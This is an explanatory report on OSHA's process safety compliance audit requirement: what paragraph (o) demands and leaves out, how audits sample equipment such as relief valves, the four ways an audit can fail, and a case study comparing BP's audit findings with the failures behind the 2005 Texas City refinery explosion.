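# Mandatory Self-Audits of Process Safety Compliance and Their Blind Spots

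## What does the US process safety rule ask of plants, and what must its audit cover?

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes. Engineers distinguish it from personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes that usually hurt one person at a time. Personal injuries happen often enough for a company to track the trend. But a plant may never have a major release, and its managers can't reliably tell from ten years without one whether a vessel wall is thinning or a relief valve will still open. Somebody has to examine the equipment, the records and the way people work to find out.

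The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, requires plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to audit their own compliance with its process safety management (PSM) standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, at least every three years. Similarly, developers of advanced AI now publish safety frameworks and largely judge for themselves whether they follow them.

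OSHA enforces the PSM standard, and its inspectors can cite an employer for violating it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects the public and the environment outside the plant, has its own accident-prevention rules. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and issues recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone.

### Why OSHA wrote the rule

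OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that announced the final rule, lists the accidents that prompted it. A methyl isocyanate release in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. An accident at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in October 1989 killed 24 people and injured 132. Accidents at Arco Chemical, BASF and IMC over the next two years killed another 27.

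After Bhopal, OSHA investigated American producers and users of methyl isocyanate and found a gap in its own rules. Its existing standards covered routine exposure to toxic substances or specified equipment for flammable liquids and gases, but none set out the precautions that prevent a large accidental release. After a release at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people in August 1985, OSHA began a trial programme of special inspections in the chemical industry. It concluded that inspectors at such plants have to examine management systems as well as physical conditions. The programme's report recommended standards that set a level of performance for managing the whole operation. It advised against specification standards, which prescribe particular equipment or methods, because they "tend to freeze technology".

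OSHA published its proposal in July 1990. Four months later Congress amended the Clean Air Act, ordering the agency to issue a chemical process safety standard and listing its minimum contents. The list includes hazard assessments, operating procedures, maintenance systems and accident investigations, but not a compliance audit. The nearest item is a periodic review of the hazard assessment and of the employer's system for responding to it. The audit requirement came from OSHA's own proposal and remained in the final rule of February 1992.

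### The elements of the standard

OSHA's standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* applies to any process that holds a listed chemical at or above its threshold quantity, or at least 10,000 pounds of certain flammable gases and liquids. The threshold is 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia. The rule therefore covers not only refineries and chemical works but also sites such as food warehouses with large enough ammonia refrigeration systems, which must meet every provision.

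The standard has fourteen elements. An employer starts by compiling process safety information, which covers chemical hazards, safe temperature and pressure limits, and equipment design. A team then uses it to carry out a process hazard analysis (PHA), a structured study of what can go wrong. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations and have a team update the study at least every five years. Written operating procedures must cover start-up, normal running, shutdown and emergencies.

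Mechanical integrity covers inspecting, testing and repairing vessels, piping, relief valves, alarms, pumps and similar equipment. Management of change requires the employer to review the safety effects of any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures before making it, except a replacement that meets the original design specification. New and significantly modified plant must have a pre-startup safety review before hazardous chemicals enter it. A hot work permit authorises welding, cutting and other work that makes sparks. Incident investigation must start within 48 hours of any event that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have done so. The remaining elements are employee participation, training, contractors, emergency planning, trade secrets and the compliance audit.

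The standard is performance-based, meaning OSHA prescribes a result and the employer chooses the means. For example, the rule sets no interval for testing a relief valve. Inspections must be as frequent as the manufacturer's recommendations and "good engineering practices" call for, and more frequent if the plant's own operating experience shows a need. In practice, the employer picks an industry code, writes a procedure and sets the interval. Even the edition of the code can depend on an earlier choice by the employer. OSHA (2006) told a consultant whose clients mostly ran ammonia refrigeration systems that a plant built and documented to a 1992 refrigeration standard need not move to the 1999 edition unless that edition required upgrades to existing equipment.

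An auditor can learn much about whether people follow the plant's procedures from records, interviews and a walk through the unit. Deciding whether those procedures are good enough is harder, because the auditor has to weigh the employer's engineering choices against outside codes that leave room for judgement. An auditor who works for the same employer is also reviewing the choices of colleagues or superiors.

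### Paragraph (o), clause by clause

The audit requirement takes up five sentences of the standard, in paragraph (o).

Under the first, employers must certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their compliance with the standard, to verify that their procedures and practices "are adequate and are being followed". The evaluation must cover every element of the standard.

An employer certifies only that it has carried out an evaluation, and can do so truthfully even after an audit that found fifty violations. The standard requires more for operating procedures, which the employer must certify every year as current and accurate. Paragraph (o) does not specify the certificate's form, who must sign it or who must receive it. OSHA's current instructions to its inspectors, in force since January 2024, give the certification clause the same limited meaning. According to their full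 text in *Program Directive No. 24-04* (2024), by which Alaska's state safety agency (AKOSH) adopted them, an employer meets the certification requirement by auditing within three years of the previous audit.

OSHA settled most questions of timing in letters to individual companies. The process safety manager of a Charleston plant that had completed an audit on July 1, 1992, asked whether the next one had to be finished or only begun three years later. OSHA (1995) answered that the company must complete it by July 1, 1995. A new plant also gets three years, counted from its start-up. In a letter to a chemical company in Pasadena, Texas, that had started up in June 1994, OSHA (1995) set the deadline for the first audit at June 1997, reasoning that the pre-startup safety review covers the beginning of a plant's life. The letter added that hiring contractors for specialty work on the process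 could bring the audit forward. The 2024 instructions repeat the three-year rule for new plants but drop this exception.

The second sentence of paragraph (o) requires the audit to be conducted by "at least one person knowledgeable in the process". OSHA's 2006 letter explained that this could be an operator or maintenance worker who thoroughly understands how the process functions, or a process engineer or operations supervisor who knows how it is supposed to work. One person is enough. OSHA recommended, but did not require, that someone on the audit also know how to audit. It would, however, consider the auditors' experience and method when judging whether the employer had complied. OSHA has since archived the letter, but the 2024 text that AKOSH adopted repeats both the definition and the point that no team is necessary.

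That wording does not prevent a unit's supervisor from auditing the unit alone. By contrast, OSHA requires a team for process hazard analysis. The team must have expertise in engineering and process operations, and must include at least one employee with experience of the specific process and one member who knows the method of analysis. The rule's trade secrets element does give auditors one protection by requiring employers to provide all the information they need, including trade secrets, although employers may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

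The third sentence requires a report of the findings but does not specify what the report must contain. The standard does list minimum contents for an incident report, including the contributing factors and any recommendations. The rule also has no scale of seriousness, so a company that sorts its findings into major and minor ones must define those categories itself.

The fourth sentence requires the employer to promptly determine and document "an appropriate response" to each finding, and to document that it has corrected the deficiencies. On a close reading, "promptly" applies to the response, and the clause about correction doesn't say how soon it must happen. A consultant noticed this and asked whether companies could take the full three years until the next audit to correct deficiencies. OSHA (1995) replied that it was "imperative that corrective actions be initiated immediately", so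 that the remedy could follow as soon as possible. In a letter to the Charleston plant a month later, OSHA interpreted the standard as requiring correction "as promptly as possible", and the 2024 instructions also call for prompt completion.

These statements show how OSHA interprets its rule, but each letter carries a notice that interpretation letters cannot create additional obligations for employers, and none defines "promptly" as a number of days. The standard is stricter about other kinds of deficiency. The employer must write a schedule for completing the actions recommended by a process hazard analysis. It must also correct equipment that is outside acceptable limits before further use, or in a safe and timely manner if it takes protective measures in the meantime. A corroded pipe therefore falls under the stricter mechanical integrity clause whether or not an auditor records it.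 Only the looser language of paragraph (o) covers a finding that training records are incomplete or that the company's system for tracking inspections does not work.

An "appropriate response" can also be to do nothing, provided that the employer documents the reason. Employers must also resolve the recommendations of incident investigations, and AKOSH's directive lists four grounds on which inspectors can accept a refusal: the analysis contains material factual errors, the measure is unnecessary for the safety of employees and contractors, an alternative gives sufficient protection, or the recommendation is infeasible. The directive's instructions on compliance audits list no such grounds for declining to act on a finding.

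The rule requires employers to keep the two most recent audit reports. With an audit every three years, the older of the two is between three and six years old. A company can lawfully discard earlier reports, and with them the evidence that a deficiency had appeared in three or four consecutive audits. By contrast, employers must keep process hazard analyses for the life of the process.

### What Appendix C adds

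OSHA described what it considered a good audit in Appendix C to the standard, *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, which covers much of what paragraph (o) omits.

| Matter | Paragraph (o), binding | Appendix C, advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | At least one person who knows the process | A trained person or team, with members who know the process and auditing techniques |
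| Independence | No requirement | A leader who is impartial towards the area under audit |
| Method | No requirement | Review of documents, inspection of the physical plant, interviews at all levels |
| Sample size | No requirement | Large enough for "a degree of confidence" in the result |
| Duration | No requirement | No recommendation |
| Correction | Prompt response to each finding, proof of correction, no deadline | Management review, priorities, timetables, named responsibility, a tracking system |
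| Circulation | No duty to send the report to OSHA | Progress reports to affected managers, a final report to managers and affected employees |

Even the advisory guidance in Appendix C recommends only limited independence. An impartial audit leader can be an employee of the same company, from another site or from headquarters, and the appendix does not suggest using an outside firm. It also says one knowledgeable person may be enough to audit a small plant.

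Appendix C opens by stating that it "neither adds nor detracts from the requirements of the standard". So an employer who lets a unit's manager lead its audit ignores OSHA's advice but does not violate paragraph (o). The advice still has some indirect force. According to the instructions that AKOSH reprinted, the standard sets no sample size, but inspectors may expect employers to explain their sampling in terms of statistical validity, and the instructions cite Appendix C on this point.

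Hot work permits show how the performance-based approach can make auditing difficult. The standard requires an employer to keep a permit only until the job is over, so an auditor who comes once every three years may find only the permits for work still in progress. OSHA acknowledged in 2006 that it could not require employers to archive old permits, but it still expected them to audit a statistically valid number. It suggested checking permits before discarding them, which a careful company will do as it goes along.

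### Who sees the result

The employer keeps the audit report. The standard does not require the employer to send it to OSHA, register a covered plant with the agency, or tell the agency that the plant exists. Employees and their representatives have a right to see the report, because the standard gives them access to all the information it requires an employer to develop, which includes the audit report. OSHA ordinarily sees a report when an inspector visits and asks for it.

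OSHA's first instructions to inspectors, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992), warned that full inspections under the standard would take so many people that the agency could make only a limited number each year. Under these instructions, which OSHA replaced in 2024, each regional office was to nominate five candidate plants annually, and a plant that had been fully inspected came off the list for the next five years. For most plants in most years, the company's own audit was therefore the only complete check on compliance that the standard provided for.

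OSHA uses the term "self-audit" only for audits that a company undertakes voluntarily, and it has a policy from 2000 on how it treats them. The policy does not cover audits that a standard requires, as AKOSH's text confirms. This exclusion affects what a company risks by putting its violations in writing.

### EPA's version, and proposals for change

EPA has an almost identical audit clause, 40 CFR 68.79, in its Risk Management Program, which protects communities around chemical plants. The agency modelled the relevant part of that programme on the PSM standard in 1996, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. A plant subject to both can cover them with one audit. Unlike OSHA, EPA later wrote rules for third-party audits. In February 2026 EPA proposed amendments to realign its requirements with OSHA's, and it expected to issue a final rule late that year.

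The wording of paragraph (o) that OSHA quoted in its 1995 letters is still in force, and no amendment to the standard since then, the latest in 2013, has changed it. The most direct challenge came in December 2013, when OSHA asked for public comment on revising the standard, including whether to require third-party compliance audits, according to the process safety consultancy Primatech's *OSHA RFI*. No proposed rule followed. In 2022 OSHA listed other possible changes, including an updated list of chemicals and wider coverage of the oil and gas industry, but AIHA (2024), an association of occupational health professionals, found the project still at the pre-rule stage two years later.

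The revision has since moved further from completion. In September 2025 OSHA transferred it to its list of long-term actions, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). It was still on that list in the next agenda, which J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) dates to July 3, 2026. The law firm Orr & Reno explains that long-term actions are those on which OSHA expects to take no new regulatory step within twelve months.

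## How is a compliance audit done, and how much can it detect?

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, publishes a handbook for auditors called *Guidelines for Auditing Process Safety Management Systems*. The handbook defines an audit as a systematic, independent review that measures a plant against a standard and follows a set procedure, so that the auditor can defend the conclusions. Auditors review the plant's management system, meaning the procedures, records and assigned duties that keep the equipment safe. CCPS leaves the search for new hazards to the process hazard analysis.

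### One audit from start to finish

To audit a large refinery, a company's managers first appoint a lead auditor and a team. According to AIChE, team members can come from the refinery, another site, headquarters, or a consulting firm. The team needs several specialists, since an engineer who can judge pipe inspection records may know little about emergency planning.

The team also needs criteria for judging the refinery. CCPS lets each company choose between the legal requirements alone and a wider set of criteria that includes its own policies and industry guidance. If a refinery ignores a company policy that has no counterpart in the PSM standard, auditors will record a deficiency only under the wider criteria. The team turns the criteria into a protocol, which is a checklist of questions linked to particular requirements, and picks the process units it will examine closely.

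Next, the auditors ask the refinery for documents. *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2023), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, says surprise audits are sometimes useful. But an audit is more efficient if the auditors can read the documents before they arrive and the refinery can make the right people available for interview. Advance notice also gives the refinery time to tidy up its files.

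The visit starts with an opening meeting and ends with a closing meeting. EPA's *Guidance for Auditing Risk Management Plans/Programs under Clean Air Act Section 112(r)* (1999), written for government auditors, follows the same order. CCPS wants senior managers to attend both meetings if they can, and to make clear that nobody will be personally blamed for the results, except in extreme cases of wrongdoing.

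Auditors read documents, interview staff and look at the plant, and they often find problems by comparing what they learn from each. For example, a written procedure may allow control-room operators to shut down a unit in an emergency without prior approval. OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007) instructed the agency's inspectors to check the procedure and then ask at least three operators whether they could really do this. For piping, OSHA suggested choosing five circuits at random and comparing the pipes in the field with their drawings. A company's own auditors can use the same methods.

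The team then decides what counts as a finding. AIChE defines a finding as a deficiency measured against the standard, and uses "observation" for cases where the plant meets the requirement but could do better. The employer's duties under paragraph (o) do not extend to observations. If the company also grades its findings by seriousness, the grade can determine how soon someone must act and which managers hear about it.

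The lead auditor presents the results at the closing meeting, where the refinery's managers can point out factual errors, and a written report follows. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests measuring how often managers accept reports on time, because a long delay can mean that the auditors did poor work or that the managers don't like bad news.

For each finding, someone proposes a remedy, and the company assigns it to a person and sets a date. Staff track each remedy until it is complete. AIChE also recommends comparing results from one audit to the next to see whether performance is improving.

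### Three questions about relief valves

For any safety measure, auditors can ask whether a written system exists, whether people follow it, and whether it controls the hazard. The answers can differ widely, as in the testing of relief valves.

A typical relief valve has a spring that holds it shut until the pressure in a vessel or pipe reaches a set value. The valve then opens and lets the excess out. Corrosion or deposits can make it stick. To test it, workers remove the valve from the plant, mount it on a test stand and raise the pressure until it pops open.

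Checking that a system exists is mostly desk work. The auditors look for a written procedure that sets a test interval for each valve, describes the test and specifies who is qualified to do it. Most large companies will pass this check. In its 2007 instructions, OSHA reported that refineries and large chemical plants typically had extensive process safety documents but had not implemented them adequately, and it told inspectors to concentrate on implementation.

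Auditors check whether people follow the procedure by comparing test dates with the required intervals. Lapses can occur even in a good system. The Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy facility in South Carolina, kept the approved intervals for its roughly 3,500 relief valves in a computerised maintenance database. But *Extending Pressure Relief Valve Inspection Intervals by Using Statistical Analysis* (Gross and Harris, 2006) describes a valve on a chilled-water system there that went ten years without a test because staff had overlooked the one due after five. The valve had corrosion build-up and a broken spring.

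A relief valve that workers test on schedule may still stop working between tests and fail to protect the vessel. Watson, Gross and Harris (2015), in *Statistical Performance Evaluation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Reliability Improvements*, analysed tests of 1,447 used valves from one site, installed for about four years on average. Twenty-nine, or 2%, did not open until the pressure reached at least 1.3 times the set value. Fifteen of those needed at least 1.5 times, which the industry classes as stuck shut. The site is not a refinery, so a refinery's failure rate may differ.

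Some of these faults are invisible from outside. Gross and Harris examined a cooling-water valve that should have opened at 90 pounds per square inch. It first opened at 145, then at 92, 93 and 93. They saw no damage or corrosion on the moving parts, and concluded that deposits had stuck the valve shut until the first opening freed it. Workers at the site sometimes lifted a valve's lever before removing it, to confirm that no pressure remained in the line. This can free a sticking valve before anyone measures it, so the fault may not appear in the test record.

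A valve can also open at the right pressure but be too small, for example if the refinery has raised a unit's output since engineers chose the valve. Auditors don't repeat the sizing calculation, because CCPS considers that engineering work and says audit teams have "neither the time nor the expertise" for it. They verify that the calculation is on file, that the engineers used the correct codes and that the required design reviews took place. They can also check whether the refinery reviewed its relief system each time it increased output, as OSHA instructed its inspectors to do. But they mostly have to trust the engineers that the valve is big enough.

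Auditors who check only that a system exists can pass one that doesn't work. *Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits* (Gyenes, 2021) describes an insecticide plant where a release of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, killed four workers in 2014. Seven years earlier, external auditors had judged the plant's gas detection system acceptable "simply because it existed", without evaluating whether it could warn workers of a toxic atmosphere. The detectors went off during the release, but their alarm level was above the exposure limit and the alarms did not reach the staff.

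The IChemE Safety Centre makes a similar distinction between checking that a company does what it says and checking that it does what it should. It advises companies that attempt the wider check to set aside money for the gaps they find.

### What a sample of 30 valves can show

Suppose the refinery has 1,000 relief valves, and the auditors choose 30 at random and check whether each is overdue for testing. If a fraction *p* of the valves is overdue, each chosen valve has a probability of 1 − *p* of being up to date. The probability that all *n* chosen valves are up to date is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one overdue valve is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

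| Overdue valves in the refinery | Average number in a sample of 30 | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 3 | 96% |
| 50 (5%) | 1.5 | 79% |
| 20 (2%) | 0.6 | 45% |
| One particular valve | 0.03 | 3% |

The formula doesn't account for auditors not choosing the same valve twice, but correcting for this raises the percentages in the table by half a point at most. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one overdue valve when 2% are overdue, auditors would need to sample about 150 valves, or about 140 with the correction, which is roughly five times the work.

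If none of the 30 sampled valves is overdue, the auditors can be 95% confident only that less than about 10% of the refinery's valves are overdue, which could still mean some 90 valves. If one sampled valve is overdue, it could be the only one in the refinery or one of more than a hundred.

Other fields also use samples of about this size. A federal rule reproduced in J. J. Keller (2021) and withdrawn at the start of 2022 allowed auditors in one kind of formal verification to sample 29 items from any population of 66 or more. By the formula above, 29 is the smallest sample that gives a 95% chance of catching a problem affecting one item in ten.

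The same sample size can work for very different populations because the chance of including a lapse depends mainly on the rate of lapses, not the size of the plant. If a site had 10,000 valves and 2% were overdue, a sample of 30 would have about a 45% chance of including an overdue one. But the chance of including one particular valve would be 0.3%, compared with 3% at a site with 1,000 valves. At Savannah River, which had 3,500 valves, a random sample of 30 would have had less than a 1% chance of including the chilled-water valve that went untested for ten years.

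Because audits rely on samples, they detect widespread lapses better than single critical defects. If a maintenance department has fallen badly behind, valves all over the plant will be overdue for maintenance, and almost any sample will include some. A single corroded valve is easy to miss, even though it may be the only protection on a dangerous vessel.

These calculations also assume that auditors recognise every overdue valve they check. A manual for tax auditors by the Multistate Tax Commission (2023) separates the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from the risk that the checking procedure is ineffective. If the refinery's auditors failed to recognise one in five of the overdue valves in their sample, perhaps because they misread certificates, the 45% chance would drop to about 38%.

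Auditors can answer some questions without sampling. OSHA told its refinery inspectors to request a list of every relief device in the chosen unit, with its test interval, the dates of its last two inspections and the date of the next. An auditor can sort such a list to see which valves are overdue. Sampling is still necessary to check that the dates are accurate, or to examine a valve's design records. A sample drawn from the list can't reveal a valve that the list omits. To find one, an auditor has to start at the equipment, note the number on a valve's tag and look for it in the records.

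### Choosing the sample by risk

ISO 19011, the international guidelines for auditing management systems, allows auditors to choose samples statistically or by judgement, as O'Leary explains in *Sampling Plans for Quality Audits*. By using judgement, a team can spend more of its time where a failure would do the most harm.

Suppose 50 of the refinery's 1,000 valves protect its most dangerous vessels. The auditors could take 20 of their 30 sampled valves from this group and the other 10 from the remaining 950. Each of the 50 valves would then have a 40% chance of selection instead of 3%, while the chance for every other valve would fall to about 1%. If the auditors checked all 50, no overdue valve in that group could be left out of the sample.

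The gain depends on knowing where the danger is. OSHA told its inspectors to choose refinery units based on factors such as the chemicals involved, the unit's age, its incident history, and what operators and employee representatives told them. It also warned them that one of the last major US refinery disasters had happened in a unit that people had thought was among the safer ones.

Choosing by risk also limits what auditors can conclude. If they check only the oldest valves and find 10% overdue, they can't assume the same rate elsewhere. If they choose at random within each risk group, they can estimate a rate for each group and combine the rates, weighted by group size. OSHA used a limited version of this method for pressure vessels. Inspectors picked one at random from the three oldest in the unit, another from the three at the highest pressure, another from the three at the highest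 temperature, and so on.

### Four ways an audit can fail

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with relief valves |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | The auditors do not record a deficiency that exists at the time | Twenty valves are overdue, but none is in the sample |
| Under-rated finding | The auditors record the deficiency in a less serious category than it belongs in | Three of 30 valves are overdue, and the auditors call it an observation about record-keeping |
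| Uncorrected finding | The employer leaves a recorded deficiency open, often past its due date | The report calls for tests on all overdue valves, and a year after the deadline nobody has done them |
| Premature closure | The employer marks the finding as resolved while the deficiency or its cause remains | Workers test the three valves in the sample, and nobody looks for others |

Only missed and under-rated findings are failures of detection or judgement by the auditors. They may miss a deficiency through bad luck in sampling, a gap in the protocol or a lack of skill, or they may detect it but misjudge how serious it is. When a finding stays open or the employer closes it too early, the auditors may have described the problem accurately. A manager who closes a finding too early may also be using poor judgement, but by then the audit has given the company the information it needed.

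A larger sample or a more skilled team can reduce the number of missed and under-rated findings, but neither will get an overdue valve tested. The company has to fund that work, enforce deadlines, and have someone go back and check the equipment before closing the finding.

Missed findings are also the hardest to count, because a company's files contain no entry for a deficiency that nobody recorded. The company can see from its tracking system which findings are overdue, and a second reader can question a rating or ask for proof of a repair. For missed findings, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests measuring the share of accident and near-miss investigations that uncover a weakness earlier audits could have detected but did not, though a company can calculate this only after something has gone wrong.

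## What had BP's auditors reported before the 2005 Texas City explosion?

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery had undergone compliance audits in 1998, 2001 and 2004. Two investigations later quoted from these audits, so readers can compare what the company's own auditors wrote with what later went wrong. The CSB completed its final report on the accident in March 2007. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, had published a wider review of BP's refineries that January.

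### How the tower overflowed

Operators were restarting the refinery's isomerisation unit, which makes high-octane components for gasoline, after a maintenance shutdown. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower without letting any out, although the startup procedure required them to send liquid on to storage. The tower filled, and liquid spilled into a pipe that ran from its top down to three relief valves near the ground. The weight of the liquid in the pipe raised the pressure until the valves opened.

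The valves discharged into a blowdown drum, which collects such releases. The drum was too small, and its stack opened to the air instead of leading to a flare that would burn off the vapour. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

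According to the CSB, the tower held 158 feet of liquid 16 minutes before the explosion, but the control room display showed operators 7.9 feet. The level transmitter was probably not calibrated for the liquid in the tower. A separate high-level alarm did not sound because its parts had worn, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read. The drum's high-level alarm also failed. Managers knew before the startup that the transmitter, the sight glass and a pressure control valve were faulty, but nobody repaired them.

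### Three compliance audits

The Baker Panel reports that auditors in January 1998, when the refinery still belonged to Amoco and had not yet become part of BP, found 44% of the actions from hazard analyses behind schedule. Six of eight hazard analyses were also overdue for their periodic update.

In March 2001, auditors from other BP sites reported that 9% of the recommendations from the refinery's hazard analyses were still open, some since 1993, and that 15% of the open ones were past due. They also found a "large number" of overdue inspections of relief systems, critical alarms, emergency shutdown systems, pressure vessels and piping. Some units had made changes without the safety review that management of change requires. Some operating procedures were out of date and did not match what people did, so the auditors recommended a full check of the procedures in every unit.

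The next team, which spent the week of March 8, 2004, at the refinery, reported that many relief valves had no engineering documentation, including the calculations that show whether a valve is big enough. The refinery had known about this for about ten years and had not finished correcting it. Inspections of critical instruments, relief valves, vessels and piping were again overdue, as were 20% of the open process safety actions. Staff were still making changes before the reviews were complete. The auditors also noted that the refinery had no formal process for sharing lessons from incidents and no formal policy on "gun drills", in which a crew talks through its response to an emergency.

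The three percentages measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. The 44% in 1998 is the share of actions that were behind schedule. The 9% in 2001 is the share of recommendations still open, whether or not they were late, and the late ones made up only about 1.4% of all recommendations ever made. The 20% in 2004 is the share of open actions that were late. The CSB found a clearer trend in the refinery's own tracking figures, in which the closure rate for process safety actions fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. At the end of 2004, the site had closed only 33% of its actions from incident investigations.

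### Warnings from outside the compliance audits

BP also audited its sites against a company policy called Getting Health, Safety, and the Environment Right, which set out 91 expectations for managers. These corporate audits overlapped with the compliance audits, but they did not measure sites against the PSM standard.

In the corporate audit of September 2003, the auditors described the condition of the refinery's equipment and infrastructure as poor and training in most areas as inadequate. They criticised a "checkbook mentality", which the CSB explains as spending only the money on hand even when it was too little to deal with known risks. They also wrote that staff let safety actions become and remain overdue "without intervention". The head of BP's sites in the area was disappointed and said many of the points had come up before.

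In March 2004 BP's internal audit department in London reviewed 35 of the previous year's corporate audits, including Texas City's. It reported that breaches of basic safety rules were widely tolerated and that major hazards were poorly understood. In response, the executive in charge of refining told sites to concentrate on vehicle safety and the control of hazardous jobs, which mostly concern personal safety. That August, an assessment of Texas City under the same policy as those audits rated the site's analysis of incident trends "poor" and reported that the site had no formal system for identifying its biggest risks.

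In late 2004, the refinery's manager commissioned a survey, rather than an audit, from the Telos Group, a consulting firm, to learn what people at the site thought about safety. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and reported in January 2005. It described "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. Telos said the main causes of accidents at the site were pressure for production, lack of time and understaffing.

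The refinery's leaders accepted the findings. In their business plan of March 15, 2005, they warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Two days later the manager summarised the Telos results for supervisors and added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". The CSB attributes this optimism to the site's low rate of personal injuries.

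The corporate audit and the survey were more worrying but less specific than the compliance audits, which listed late inspections and missing documents under separate headings. A maintenance planner who reads that an employee fears an explosion, or that the equipment is in poor condition, still doesn't know which alarm to repair.

### What the auditors could have seen

The CSB concluded that BP's auditors had already identified many of the process safety deficiencies that caused the accident. It also noted that each audit lasted only one week, covered every element of the standard but not in every unit, and concentrated on management systems instead of verifying what people did. Neither the 2001 nor the 2004 audit named the isomerisation unit in a finding.

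The refinery had 30 process units and the standard has 14 elements, which makes 420 combinations. Any team with only a week would have had to check a sample of them.

But the auditors' sample included this unit, so sampling does not explain why they recorded nothing specific about it. They looked at its hazard analyses and incident investigations in 2001, and at seven elements there in 2004, including operating procedures, mechanical integrity and pre-startup safety reviews. After the explosion, OSHA inspectors who concentrated on the same unit cited BP for 301 wilful violations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors, since OSHA counted each instance separately and knew where to look.

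Accounts differ on how much the auditors saw of daily practice. The Baker Panel says that BP's audit teams generally spent 60 to 70% of their time in the field, mostly talking to operators, maintenance workers and others who worked with the equipment. But BP's own investigation of the accident agreed with the CSB that audits at Texas City had focused on documented systems "rather than actual practices". Both accounts can be true if the auditors used their time in the field mainly to confirm that the required systems were in place.

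The refinery's computers stored data from earlier startups. The CSB used this data to show that the liquid in this tower had risen above the level transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of the startups in the previous five years. In nearly half, it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not review the data. An auditor who compared a few startup records with the written procedure would probably have noticed the high levels.

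### Matching the failures to the findings

The table compares each main failure behind the accident with the closest audit finding. "Found" means that the deficiency already existed in the unit and a finding covered it, even if the finding didn't name the unit. "General terms" means that auditors reported the same kind of weakness elsewhere or across the refinery. The CSB published only the compliance findings it considered noteworthy, so "missed" means that neither investigation reported a matching finding.

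| Failure behind the accident | Closest audit finding | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had completed the required study of the unit's relief system | 2004: no sizing calculations for many relief valves, a problem known for about ten years | Found |
| Operators had little practice in handling abnormal events | 2004: no formal policy on gun drills | Found |
| The tower's level instruments and the alarms did not work | 2001 and 2004: overdue tests of critical alarms and instruments | General terms |
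| The startup procedure was out of date | 2001: some units' procedures were out of date and did not match practice | General terms |
| Most earlier releases from the blowdown drum went uninvestigated | 2001 and 2004: late action after investigations, no formal way to share lessons | General terms |
| Occupied trailers stood near the unit without a proper safety review | 2001 and 2004: changes made without a review or before its completion | General terms |
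| The tower had no upper operating limit for liquid level | 2003 corporate audit only: concern about the system of operating limits | General terms |
| Three hazard analyses did not consider that the tower might overflow into the drum | 2004: hazard analyses did not define safeguards in enough detail | Missed |
| The blowdown stack opened to the air, contrary to company standards | None reported | Missed |

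The CSB also blamed fatigue, a poor shift handover and the lack of a qualified supervisor during the startup. It reports no compliance finding on any of these.

The relief system study is the clearest case of a deficiency that auditors found and the company left uncorrected. It should have been complete before the unit's first hazard analysis in 1993, which produced an action to check the size of the relief valves. A contractor then studied the pipes leading into the blowdown drum but left out the one from this tower. In March 1994 an engineer wrongly concluded that the study had covered them all, so the refinery closed the action. It therefore would not have been among the 1993 recommendations that the auditors counted as open in 2001.

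In 2002 engineers on an environmental project discovered that the study had not been done and that budget cuts had postponed it until the end of 2004. The unit's 2003 hazard analysis again called for a review of the relief valves, due on March 31, 2005. That was eight days after the explosion, so a count of overdue actions would not have included it either. The 2004 auditors learned of the wider problem because engineering documents were missing. The study was 12 years overdue by the day of the accident, as the CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, pointed out in ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007).

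Completing the study might not have been enough. The industry guideline at the time listed 16 causes of excess pressure, but not overfilling a vessel. Safety reviewers had earlier dismissed an overflow of this tower as not credible because they expected the level transmitter and alarm to prevent it.

The training problem also persisted after auditors reported it. BP audited operator training separately, and those audits, unlike the compliance audits, named the group of units that included isomerisation. The CSB reports that the 2003 training audit found no gun drill programme there. Twenty-four days later, the refinery marked the action to create one as complete, but the 2004 training audit still found no programme. The control room operator's records show a single drill, in May 2004.

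The audits may not have identified the problems with these instruments, even in general terms. The auditors reported overdue tests of critical instruments, but the refinery had never put the tower's level instruments on its critical list, although the 1993 hazard analysis relied on them to prevent overfilling. Staff could therefore have completed every overdue critical test without checking them. The CSB found no record of any work on the transmitter in the five years before the accident. Technicians did test the drum's alarm, usually by pushing its float with a rod, but this method hid the damage to the float. An auditor who compared the dates of these tests with the required intervals would have found nothing wrong.

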